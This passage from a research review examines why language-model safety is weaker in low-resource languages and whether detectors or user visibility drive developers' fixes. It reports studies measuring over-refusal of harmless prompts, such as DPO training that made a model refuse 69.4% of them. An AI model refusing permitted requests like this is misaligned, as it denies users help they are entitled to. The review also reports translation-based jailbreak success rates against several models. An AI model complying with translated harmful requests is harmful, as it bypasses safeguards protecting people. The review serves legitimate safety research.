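| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With unrelated harmless prompts, the classifier worked almost perfectly in every language, as in the earlier study. With look-alike prompts, it stayed reliable in French but was close to guessing in Amharic. Its score fell by an average of 0.02 in high-resource languages, 0.04 in medium-resource ones and 0.28 in low-resource ones. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern.

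When Balani and Panda took the look-alikes from XSTest, a test of needless refusals, they also changed the harmful prompts, so the look-alikes may not account for the whole fall. They also call the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests", presumably by mistake, since XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones.

Translation quality doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but the classifier's score fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. How a model splits words into tokens may matter more. For the equivalent of one English word, Qwen2.5 needs about eight tokens in Telugu and about five in Amharic. Once Balani and Panda adjusted for both token count and translation quality, the link with resource level was no longer statistically significant. Token counts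 don't fully explain the differences either, because Hindi needs as many tokens as Amharic but its score fell by only 0.07. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

Oppong and colleagues reached the most pessimistic result. They had native speakers correct translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and then write a second version of each that fitted the local culture. For each language they calculated the difference between harmful and harmless averages, *r*ₗ, and compared it with the English direction *r*:

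share retained = (*r* · *r*ₗ) / (*r* · *r*) × 100%

In the invented example, language A retains 72% of the English signal and language B retains 4%. These are the measured values for the literal translations, at one middle layer of each model:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

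Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main obstacle. All the models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured hidden states without changing them, so it can't prove that the weak signal causes the failures. In Amharic, the models may not have understood the questions.

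### Which results can hold together

The findings of Wang and colleagues and of Ivanova are compatible, because a direction can be shared by languages with a lot of training data, and by a close relative such as Belarusian, without extending to Tajik.

Aziz and colleagues can also be right about blatant requests while Balani and Panda are right about subtle ones. In Swahili, a model may distinguish a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe but confuse a dangerous question with an innocent one that uses the same words. The model could then use the signal to catch many attacks, but it would also refuse harmless questions. The first two of these findings would conflict only if the classifier had also failed on the easy prompts, and it did not.

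Aziz and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues, but part of the conflict arises because they measured different things. The share retained depends on the size of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts' scores, while the 85% figure depends only on which prompts score higher. If the harmful prompts in language B always scored 2.2 and the harmless ones always 2.0, language B would retain only 4% of the English signal, yet every harmful prompt would still rank above every harmless one.

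The negative values mean that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Such scores would usually rank most pairs wrongly, but Aziz and colleagues found nothing like that in Amharic. The two groups used different prompts, layers and directions, any of which could explain the disagreement. To settle it, researchers would have to run both measurements on the same prompts.

The retained signal is consistent with refusal behaviour for Swahili in Llama, the only case where a substantial signal was retained. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. But Qwen2.5 also refused far more in Swahili (22.9%) than in Amharic (4.4%), even though it retained almost no signal in either language, so the share retained is at best a rough guide to behaviour.

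The claim in the paper's title that these are "not representation failures" is too strong. Its text rules out only a complete absence of harm information. Small open models probably have a weak, coarse harm signal in languages such as Swahili and also fail to act on it. It is unknown whether the much larger commercial models have the same weakness, because outsiders can't read their hidden states.

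### Training on translated examples

Translating English safety data and training on it, the obvious fix, can go badly when the model barely knows the language, as Shen and colleagues' results with Llama 2 show. Training the model to imitate good replies in several languages helped high-resource languages about twice as much as low-resource ones. Further training against a multilingual reward model then raised the share of harmful replies from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource languages and from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource ones, undoing much of the improvement.

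Shen and colleagues' reward model, which is a detector, stayed at chance level in the low-resource languages even though they had trained it on translated preference data in those languages. When they trained the language model on one language at a time, high-resource examples made it safer only in high-resource languages, and low-resource examples hardly made it safer in any. Their safety tests used only harmful prompts, so it is unknown how much the training also made the model refuse harmless ones.

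In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama 2 in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic. Their method disturbs the model's hidden states during training to push it towards harmful answers, and trains it to refuse anyway. This is meant to help the model resist attacks it has never seen. After each language, they trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

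They report that this cut bypass rates by 75% compared with the original model and by 71% compared with the same training in English alone. Bypass rate here means the share of direct harmful requests that an automated grader marked as successfully answered. The percentages match the average over all nine languages tested, for the version whose ordinary conversations were in English:

| Training | Average of nine languages | Spanish | Greek | Swahili | Amharic |
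|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| English only | 3.6% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Six languages | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates were low to begin with, so a 75% reduction means about three fewer harmful answers per 100 requests, the number Dunca and colleagues tested in each language. English-only training is also a weak baseline, because it raised the bypass rate in English from 4.7% to 7.0%. The improvement in Greek is encouraging because the model had no safety training in Greek.

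The Swahili and Amharic figures are nearly useless. The grader had been validated only in English, and when Dunca and colleagues checked it on replies to benign requests, its accuracy was 76% in English and 0% in both Swahili and Amharic. It probably never recognised when a reply in these languages did what the user had asked, which would explain why the original model appeared almost perfectly safe in Amharic. Training needed no detector in the target languages because the examples kept their English labels, but checking whether the training worked in those languages does require one.

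It is also unknown here how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Dunca and colleagues checked general knowledge with a multiple-choice test, and scores mostly held steady, but a model can do well on such a test and still refuse too many harmless requests.

Whether this kind of repair works may depend on data quality. The version of MULBERE that used ordinary conversations in several languages did worse than the one with English conversations, probably because the free translation software sometimes produced gibberish. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered preference examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also describe a study in which training open models to imitate an OpenAI model's refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points until the researchers removed its ambiguous replies.

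### Adjusting the cutoff

If a model's internal states distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but the model refuses too rarely, a small number of examples may be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states for prompts in ten high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. When the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, their method strengthens the harm signal inside the model without changing its weights. Replies take at most about 2% longer.

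With the repair, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2% across six low-resource languages and three models, while wrongful refusals rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The repair needed no existing detector for Swahili or Khmer, since it in effect builds one from what the model already represents. The 64 prompts were machine translations with labels carried over from English.

The averages obscure high rates of wrongful refusal in some languages. In Sinhala, Qwen2.5 went from refusing 41.4% of harmful prompts to 74.7%, but its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 11.6% to 25.6%. In Yoruba, it already refused 39.8% of harmless prompts, and this rose to 48.6%. These prompts were again easy to recognize as harmless, so wrongful refusals could be much more common for questions that only sound dangerous. Balani and Panda's results give good reason to expect this in Amharic.

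Examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With examples from high-resource languages alone, Qwen and Gemma got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but Llama got worse. Adding the 64 target-language prompts made Llama better at this than the original model in all six languages.

The remaining failures differed by model. For Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless, which better labels might fix. For Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but that Qwen answered even with a stronger signal. In Amharic, Qwen answered 52% of all harmful prompts despite a correct label and a stronger signal. Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a refusal, in which case it needs training on more Amharic text before other fixes can work.

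GPT-4o mini judged which replies were refusals. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of 600 replies, and most of its errors were replies wrongly labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. This repair also requires access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders can apply it to Gemma but not to Claude or GPT.

### Native text and local detectors

Work on Singlish shows what a developer can do with local text and a local detector. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) comes mostly from researchers at GovTech Singapore, a government agency. They used posts from local forums to retrain SEA-LION, the South-East Asian model that produced so much abuse in the Singapore toxicity tests. GPT-4o wrote the safe replies to toxic prompts, guided by a list of offensive Singlish words.

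They compared simple imitation with DPO, which needs pairs of replies, and with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies marked good or bad. KTO can therefore also learn from harmless prompts that have a good answer but no bad one. LionGuard, a detector for Singlish, scored the replies.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
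|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Imitation, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

All the methods were about equally good at reducing toxic replies, but some made the model unusable for ordinary purposes (last column). DPO without imitation made it refuse 69.4% of harmless prompts, because every training example rewarded a refusal. KTO had the same problem when Lim and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the training data. When they included them, safety training added less than one wrongful refusal per hundred harmless prompts.

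Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, which fits the fall in the share of unsafe prompts the model did not refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%. LionGuard flagged 83% fewer replies as toxic. The true reduction may be larger, because the model refused so many unsafe prompts that nearly all the replies LionGuard still flagged must have been refusals. Perhaps the model repeated offensive words while declining to use them.

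Measuring this success required a detector for the target language, and the training posts came from a collection by two of LionGuard's creators, who also worked on this study. Singlish is also an easier case than Twi. It is an English creole, so a model trained on English can already process much of it, and Lim and colleagues had 25,000 training examples.

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and put a guard model in front of it. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one from a South-East Asian language model, using 266,444 prompts in English and nine languages of the region. On ordinary unsafe prompts, Llama Guard's detection rate fell from 59% in English to 50% across the ten languages, and OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 60% to 29%. SEALGuard detected 97% of unsafe prompts, including jailbreaks. Its base model was already proficient in the languages but recognised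 harm in them poorly until it had safety training, which raised its F1 score from 26 to 98.

SEALGuard's precision was 99%, so only one in 100 of its alarms was false. But harmful prompts made up more than a third of the collection, and they are much rarer in ordinary use. If the test had the same mix as the collection, this precision implies that the guard wrongly blocks about 0.6% of harmless prompts. If one in every 1,000 requests were harmful, it would block about six harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. That may be acceptable, but the guard may do worse on prompts outside the collection.

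## Does fixability follow detectors or visibility? The argument premise by premise

Researchers have made models safer in low-resource languages by retraining them, adjusting a cutoff or adding a guard. Whether developers use such repairs in their products, and what prompts them to, is a separate question. The contrast between English and languages such as Zulu seems to answer it with a simple argument:

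1. Speakers of low-resource languages see these failures as clearly as English speakers see theirs.
2. Detectors for these languages are missing or weak.
3. The failures persist.
4. Nothing else relevant differs between these languages and English.

If all four premises are true, detectors determine which failures developers fix, and visibility to users does not.

Even a perfect comparison between English and Zulu would show only that visibility is not enough without a detector. It wouldn't show that a detector is enough on its own, since English has both. Translated jailbreaks are a partial test of that, because developers can grade them in English but few ordinary users see them. They still work on some recent models in Zulu and Yoruba, so being able to score a failure doesn't guarantee a fix either.

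### Whether speakers see the failures equally well

A failure can be equally clear to users of two languages but put much more pressure on the developer in one of them. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million English-speaking users and 10,000 Zulu-speaking users, 1% of each group encounters a serious failure, and 1% of those people complain. The developer receives 10,000 complaints in English and one in Zulu. Low-resource languages may therefore lack both detectors and pressure on developers, in which case they aren't evidence about which of the two matters.

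One reply is that some languages with weak detectors, such as Bengali, have enormous numbers of speakers. Their numbers help only if those speakers use the chatbot, complain and matter commercially to its developer. Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar and still took years to act on warnings from local organisations.

A better reply concerns harmful compliance, because developers have known about it for years. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about GPT-4's weakness in Zulu before publishing it in 2023, and every other developer could then read about it. That awareness has not been enough to close the Zulu gap across the industry. In a 2026 test, translation into Zulu still worked on 27% of harmful tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for Qwen3-Max.

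It worked on only 4% for GPT-4o, a model from the company that received the warning. That could mean a direct warning helps, but GPT-4o may also have understood Zulu less well than the newer models. The premise is therefore reasonable for insults in a user's own language, but it doesn't establish the equal pressure on developers that the argument needs.

### Whether detectors are really missing

A developer without a Zulu detector can translate text into English and run an English detector. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tests this method on human-written, human-labelled comments in 17 languages. For each language, it compares the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text but had not trained on similar data. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. Seven languages also had a classifier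 trained on similar data, and translation beat it in three of them.

Choosing the best combination after seeing the scores makes translation look slightly better than it would in practice. In 12 of 16 languages, translation beat one fixed multilingual classifier applied to the original text. The result is still a serious objection to the claim that these languages have no usable detector.

However, translation gave a smaller advantage in languages with less text, where developers need it most, and in languages with poorer translations. Only one of the 17 languages, Amharic, had fewer than a million documents in the web collection used to measure resources, while German had 428 million. Some language models also refused to translate toxic comments. Extra training on translation reduced these refusals but sometimes made detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

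Developers also have their own detectors, so a public list doesn't show what they can measure. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a detector built on GPT-4o. OpenAI tested it in 40 languages and found that it improved on the previous version in 98% of them. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old performance), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

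These ratios show that the detector OpenAI was still replacing in September 2024 barely worked in Bengali or Telugu. OpenAI measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs and can't exceed 1. The old Bengali score was therefore at most 1/5.6, or 0.18, and the old Telugu score was at most 0.16.

That supports the premise for the years when researchers first measured the safety gap, but the premise is less clearly true now. Bengali has had a better OpenAI detector since 2024 and a dedicated guard model since 2026, while there is still little evidence of an effective detector for Zulu or Hmong, so anyone who uses the argument today has to specify which languages it covers.

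### Whether the failures persist

Some recent results suggest that the safety gap in low-resource languages has closed. Lee and colleagues reran the MultiJail requests on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap had largely closed for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English. If the failures have mostly stopped, there is little left to attribute to missing detectors.

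But MultiJail's low-resource languages are all widely spoken, and Migone still found high bypass rates across 78 low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri in which safety weakened steadily across 12 Indic languages as resources declined. Requiring answers in a fixed data format also increased refusals there without preventing jailbreaks, so a developer who counted refusals could mistakenly think the problem was solved.

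The failures therefore persist in some low-resource languages and have shrunk in others, so comparing these languages with each other is more useful than comparing Zulu with English. The gap seems to have shrunk most in languages with a well-known benchmark. This fits a broader detector hypothesis, that developers fix what they can measure by any means, such as a translated test set and an English-reading judge. But the benchmark languages also have more speakers and more text than most of Migone's languages, so their improvement could equally come from commercial interest or from models' better skills in those languages.

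### GPT-4's failures regrouped by detector coverage

The weakest premise is that nothing else relevant differs, as the 2023 results for GPT-4 show. Yong and colleagues translated their requests into twelve languages. Perspective API lists four of them as supported (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) and does not list the other eight. The table shows the average bypass rate for each group, with each language weighted equally.

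| Languages | On Perspective's list | Resource level | Average bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | Yes | High | 3.4% |
| Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | No | Medium | 8.3% |
| Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | No | Low | 35.2% |

The averages are 3.4% for covered languages and 21.8% for uncovered ones. This large gap fits the detector hypothesis, but the table can't separate the effect of a detector from the effect of having more text, because all the covered languages are high-resource and none of the uncovered ones are.

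Perspective also can't explain the largest difference in the table, a 27-point rise in the bypass rate from medium-resource to low-resource languages, because it covers neither group. Something other than detectors must account for most of the variation, unless OpenAI had private detectors that worked in Hebrew and Thai but not in Zulu.

Individual languages fit neither hypothesis neatly. Ukrainian, which Perspective doesn't cover, had a bypass rate of 2.3%, while Hindi, which it does cover, had 6.5%. Bengali had 13.3% and Italian 0.6%, although Bengali has far more speakers to notice a failure.

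The amount of text explains some of these cases. *Translate, then Detect* gives document counts from a large web collection for six of the twelve languages:

| Language | Web documents | On Perspective's list | GPT-4 bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 219 million | Yes | 0.6% |
| Arabic | 58 million | Yes | 3.7% |
| Ukrainian | 48 million | No | 2.3% |
| Thai | 36 million | No | 10.4% |
| Hindi | 21 million | Yes | 6.5% |
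| Hebrew | 14 million | No | 7.1% |

Ukrainian has more than twice as much text as Hindi, which may be why GPT-4 was safer in Ukrainian. Arabic and Ukrainian have similar amounts of text and similar bypass rates, and so do Hindi and Hebrew, although Perspective covers only one language in each pair. This suggests that coverage made little difference. Thai suggests that coverage did matter, since it has more text than Hindi but no coverage and a higher bypass rate.

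The 2023 MultiJail results for ChatGPT fit the detector hypothesis better. Deng and colleagues put Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese in one resource group. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 7.9% in Vietnamese, which Perspective doesn't cover, and the group average implies about 2.5% for the other two. In the next group, its rate was above 15% in Thai and averaged about 9% or less in Arabic and Korean, both of which Perspective covers. But the groups are small, and half of this evidence again depends on Thai, whose higher rate could be due to some peculiarity of the language, such as a script that puts no spaces between words.

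None of these comparisons tests how developers respond over time. Yong and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, three months after the model's release, so user complaints had had little time to affect it. They also state that they show how the attack works, not why. Their figures are best read as a measure of how far OpenAI's original safety training reached.

### Closeness to English

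One rival explanation is that developers fix problems in English and the fixes spread to languages that the model represents similarly. On this view, Zulu lags because the model represents a Zulu sentence very differently from the same sentence in English. A Zulu detector would not change this unless the developer trained the model with it.

The toxicity results support this explanation. Li and colleagues reduced toxicity in 16 other languages by training on English pairs alone, so a language does not need its own detector or training data to benefit. Perspective covered every language in the study, so detector coverage can't explain why some improved more than others.

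In the smallest model, sentence retrieval accuracy, the measure of closeness to English, had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity. A linear fit on closeness therefore accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The rest could come from chance, differences in the toxicity of the prompts, or Perspective's uneven accuracy.

Closeness to English can't fully explain how well a repair transfers, because the same kind of training transfers differently from task to task. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which English-dominated preference tuning made models worse at answering questions in other languages, while an English reward model worked across languages for summaries. They also cite findings that refusals transfer poorly, even to Chinese. A developer therefore can't assume that a language close enough to English for one repair is close enough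 for another.

Grok is even harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues found that its versions without reasoning gave unsafe replies 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. No language has better detectors than English or more users to complain, so closeness to English, detectors and visibility all wrongly predict that Grok should be safest in English.

### Developer effort

Zhang and colleagues have not established why Grok got these results, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. More generally, a developer may leave a failure unfixed because it has other priorities, even when it can measure the failure or users can see it.

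Models from different developers do behave very differently in the same languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* gives average refusal rates for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Khmer:

| Model | Developer | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 94.5% | 70.3% |
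| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 85.6% | 28.8% |

All three developers could use the same public detectors, and a Khmer speaker could recognise a harmful answer from any of the models, so neither factor explains why Gemma refused more than twice as often as the others. Google may have worked harder on safety in these languages, trained Gemma on more text in them (which would also bring their representations closer to English), or had better private detectors. The comparison rules out public detectors as the whole explanation but doesn't show what caused the difference.

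Evidence from social media clarifies the role of effort. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system in which software finds likely hate speech and human moderators review it. At reported staffing levels, moderation meaningfully reduced exposure to hateful tweets in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. Perspective covers all six languages, so having a detector was not enough. The paper attributes the differences to the volume of content, the accuracy of detection and the failure to assign staff in proportion to either.

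Platforms can also put less effort into moderation while detectors remain available. Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their rules since 2024, even as toxic speech has risen. Detectors are of little use to a company that no longer wants to remove the content they find.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025) defends the effort explanation most directly. It reports interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The experts described a shortage of data, but they also said that companies control the user data local researchers would need and invest little in countries where they make little profit. The interviews are good evidence of how specialists see the problem, but they can't establish how much safer Swahili users would be if companies spent more.

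The effort explanation also has a weakness, because it can fit any result. Whether a model is safe or unsafe in Bengali, the result can be attributed to how hard its developer tried. Testing the explanation requires a separate measure of effort, such as the number of native speakers a developer pays or the amount of safety data it collects in each language, but developers rarely publish either number.

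### Whether detectors cause investment or follow it

Even a strong correlation between detectors and safety would not show that detectors make models safer. Companies build detectors for languages in which they already see a reason to invest. The same reason may lead them to hire testers, collect safety data and answer complaints in those languages. Detectors and safe models would then appear together even if the detectors had no effect.

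In Perspective's case, visible harm came before the detector. Hartmann and colleagues describe how its 2017 launch followed prominent harassment campaigns and ethnic violence linked to social media. That same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Public anger created demand for more moderation than human reviewers could handle, and automated tools met that demand. Facebook likewise began building detection software for Burmese after years of complaints about hatred in Myanmar.

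In cases like these, visibility leads to detectors. Users see a failure, the public pressures the company, the company builds a detector, and engineers use it to reduce the failure. Neither visibility nor detectors alone determine fixability, because nobody would build the detector without public pressure, and the company might need a detector to know how to respond.

Better models can also produce better detectors. OpenAI's 2024 moderation model improved in Bengali and Telugu, probably partly because GPT-4o understood those languages better than the model behind the previous moderation model did. The same improvement could help OpenAI's chatbots recognise a harmful request in Bengali. Detection and chatbot safety could then improve at about the same time because the models understood the language better, even if the detector did nothing to make the chatbots safer.

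*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* attributes weak multilingual safety to a combination of English-centred datasets, little material in low-resource languages, and evaluations that miss real linguistic and cultural diversity. Only the last of these is a measurement problem. This diagnosis is probably more accurate than any single-cause explanation, but it doesn't show which problem a developer should tackle first.

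### Fixing a failure and knowing that it is fixed

The detector hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a developer needs a detector in a language to reduce a failure there, and the second is that the developer needs one to find out whether the failure has decreased.

The first claim is false as a general rule, since English-only training made models less toxic even in Hindi and Korean. That training still needed labelled English examples, so someone had to be able to identify toxicity in at least one language. For refusals, English training carries over less well, and a detector in the target language may be more useful, provided it works. The multilingual reward model did no better than chance for Llama 2.

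The second claim is more plausible. The same training might have worked just as well in Swahili, but a developer could not have used Perspective to confirm it. Without a way to measure the effect, a developer might abandon a fix that works or keep one that doesn't.

However, native speakers can also measure toxicity at modest cost. At ten seconds a reply and the top rate that de Wynter and colleagues paid, three raters could each judge 1,000 replies for a total of about $390. A developer that checked ten model releases a year in 100 languages would spend less than $400,000. Finding and supporting the raters would add to this, as would judging detailed answers to dangerous requests, which takes longer than ten seconds. Still, a company that trains leading models could afford it, so the lack of a detector is a poor excuse for not knowing how toxic its model is in Swahili.

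A detector adds speed. Engineers may want to score millions of replies during training and test many versions of a model each week, which human raters can't do. A durable fix also needs a new check for every later model, and a developer is more likely to repeat a check that takes little time or money. Detectors therefore probably make durable fixes more likely without being strictly necessary for them.

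Detectors can also give false assurance when a developer uses the same one to train and evaluate a model. If a Zulu detector missed local slurs and a developer trained against it, the measured failure rate could fall to almost zero while Zulu speakers kept seeing the slurs. The developer would have to ask those speakers to learn whether the detector had helped.

### A before-and-after test

A better test would follow languages over time. Researchers would choose some languages that gain a detector and others with similar amounts of text that do not. They would put the same prompts, written by native speakers, to models from before and after the change. Native speakers would then rate the replies without knowing which model had written them. Subtracting one change from the other estimates the effect of the detector:

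effect = (change in languages that gain a detector) − (change in languages that do not)

The subtraction removes improvements that all languages share, such as those from a better base model. If the researchers sort the languages by number of users, they can also test the visibility hypothesis. This table uses invented figures for the average share of replies that native speakers rate as harmful.

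| Languages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, many users | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| New detector, few users | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| No new detector, many users | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| No new detector, few users | 30% | 26% | −4 points |

Among languages with few users, failure rates fall by 12 points where there is a new detector and 4 points where there isn't, a difference of 8 points. Among languages with many users, they fall by 20 and 6 points, a difference of 14. Having many users makes a difference of only 2 points without a detector but 8 points with one. Real results like these would suggest that detectors matter more than visibility, and that developers make better use of a detector when many people are watching. If failure rates had fallen by 20 points in every language with many users, with or without a detector, the results would better support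 the visibility hypothesis.

The estimate is valid only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the new detectors. Researchers can partly check this by including two or three earlier models. If Bengali was already improving faster than its comparison language before it gained a detector, the later difference is weak evidence that the detector helped.

The test also needs many languages. A sample of 1,000 replies measures the rate in one language precisely enough, since a true rate of 20% would usually produce a measured rate within about 2.5 points. But rates also vary between languages for reasons unrelated to the test. GPT-4's bypass rates ranged from 16% to 53% across four low-resource languages, so comparing one language with another could easily mislead.

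OpenAI upgraded its detector on 26 September 2024, and researchers could check whether its chatbots then improved more in languages where the detector had improved more. They would have to compare degrees of improvement because the detector improved in about 39 of the 40 tested languages, leaving hardly any as an untouched comparison. They would also need saved replies from the older chatbots or continued access to them, and would have to allow for the general gains in language ability that GPT-4o brought. OpenAI didn't say in its public announcement whether it used this detector to train its chatbots.

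*IndicGuard*, the guard model from June 2026, may be a cleaner case. It covers English and ten South Asian languages, including Bengali and Marathi, but not Assamese, Odia or Nepali. An outside team built it, so its release is less tied to improvements in any one company's chatbot. If later models become safer in Marathi than in Nepali, after allowing for earlier trends, that would be some evidence for the detector hypothesis. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because developers may not have used the guard.

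When Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, 18 languages will lose a free public detector at once, creating a reverse experiment. If that detector was keeping toxicity low, later models should become more toxic in those languages relative to similar languages that Perspective never covered. The large developers have their own detectors, so any effect is more likely to appear in models from universities and small companies. Saving replies from current models now would give researchers a baseline for comparison.

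No published study seems to have compared languages this way. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) comes fairly close in method. It analysed 412 million public Facebook comments by adult users in the United States, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff for action because they should otherwise be much alike. It found that automated enforcement led people to follow the rules more closely. The study isolates a detector's effect far better than any comparison between Hindi and Zulu can, but it covers only English and measures the behaviour of people on a platform rather than the safety of a language model.

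*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) has a useful design for studying training methods. It trains four open models on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tests them on MultiJail in those languages and six others. Researchers could adapt this by randomly choosing which low-resource languages get a detector. In some of those languages they would use it only to select the best version of the model, and in others they would also train against it. If native speakers rated every version, the experiment could show whether a detector helps to fix a failure or mainly helps to confirm the fix. Only the record of real products can show whether a company would bother to use one.
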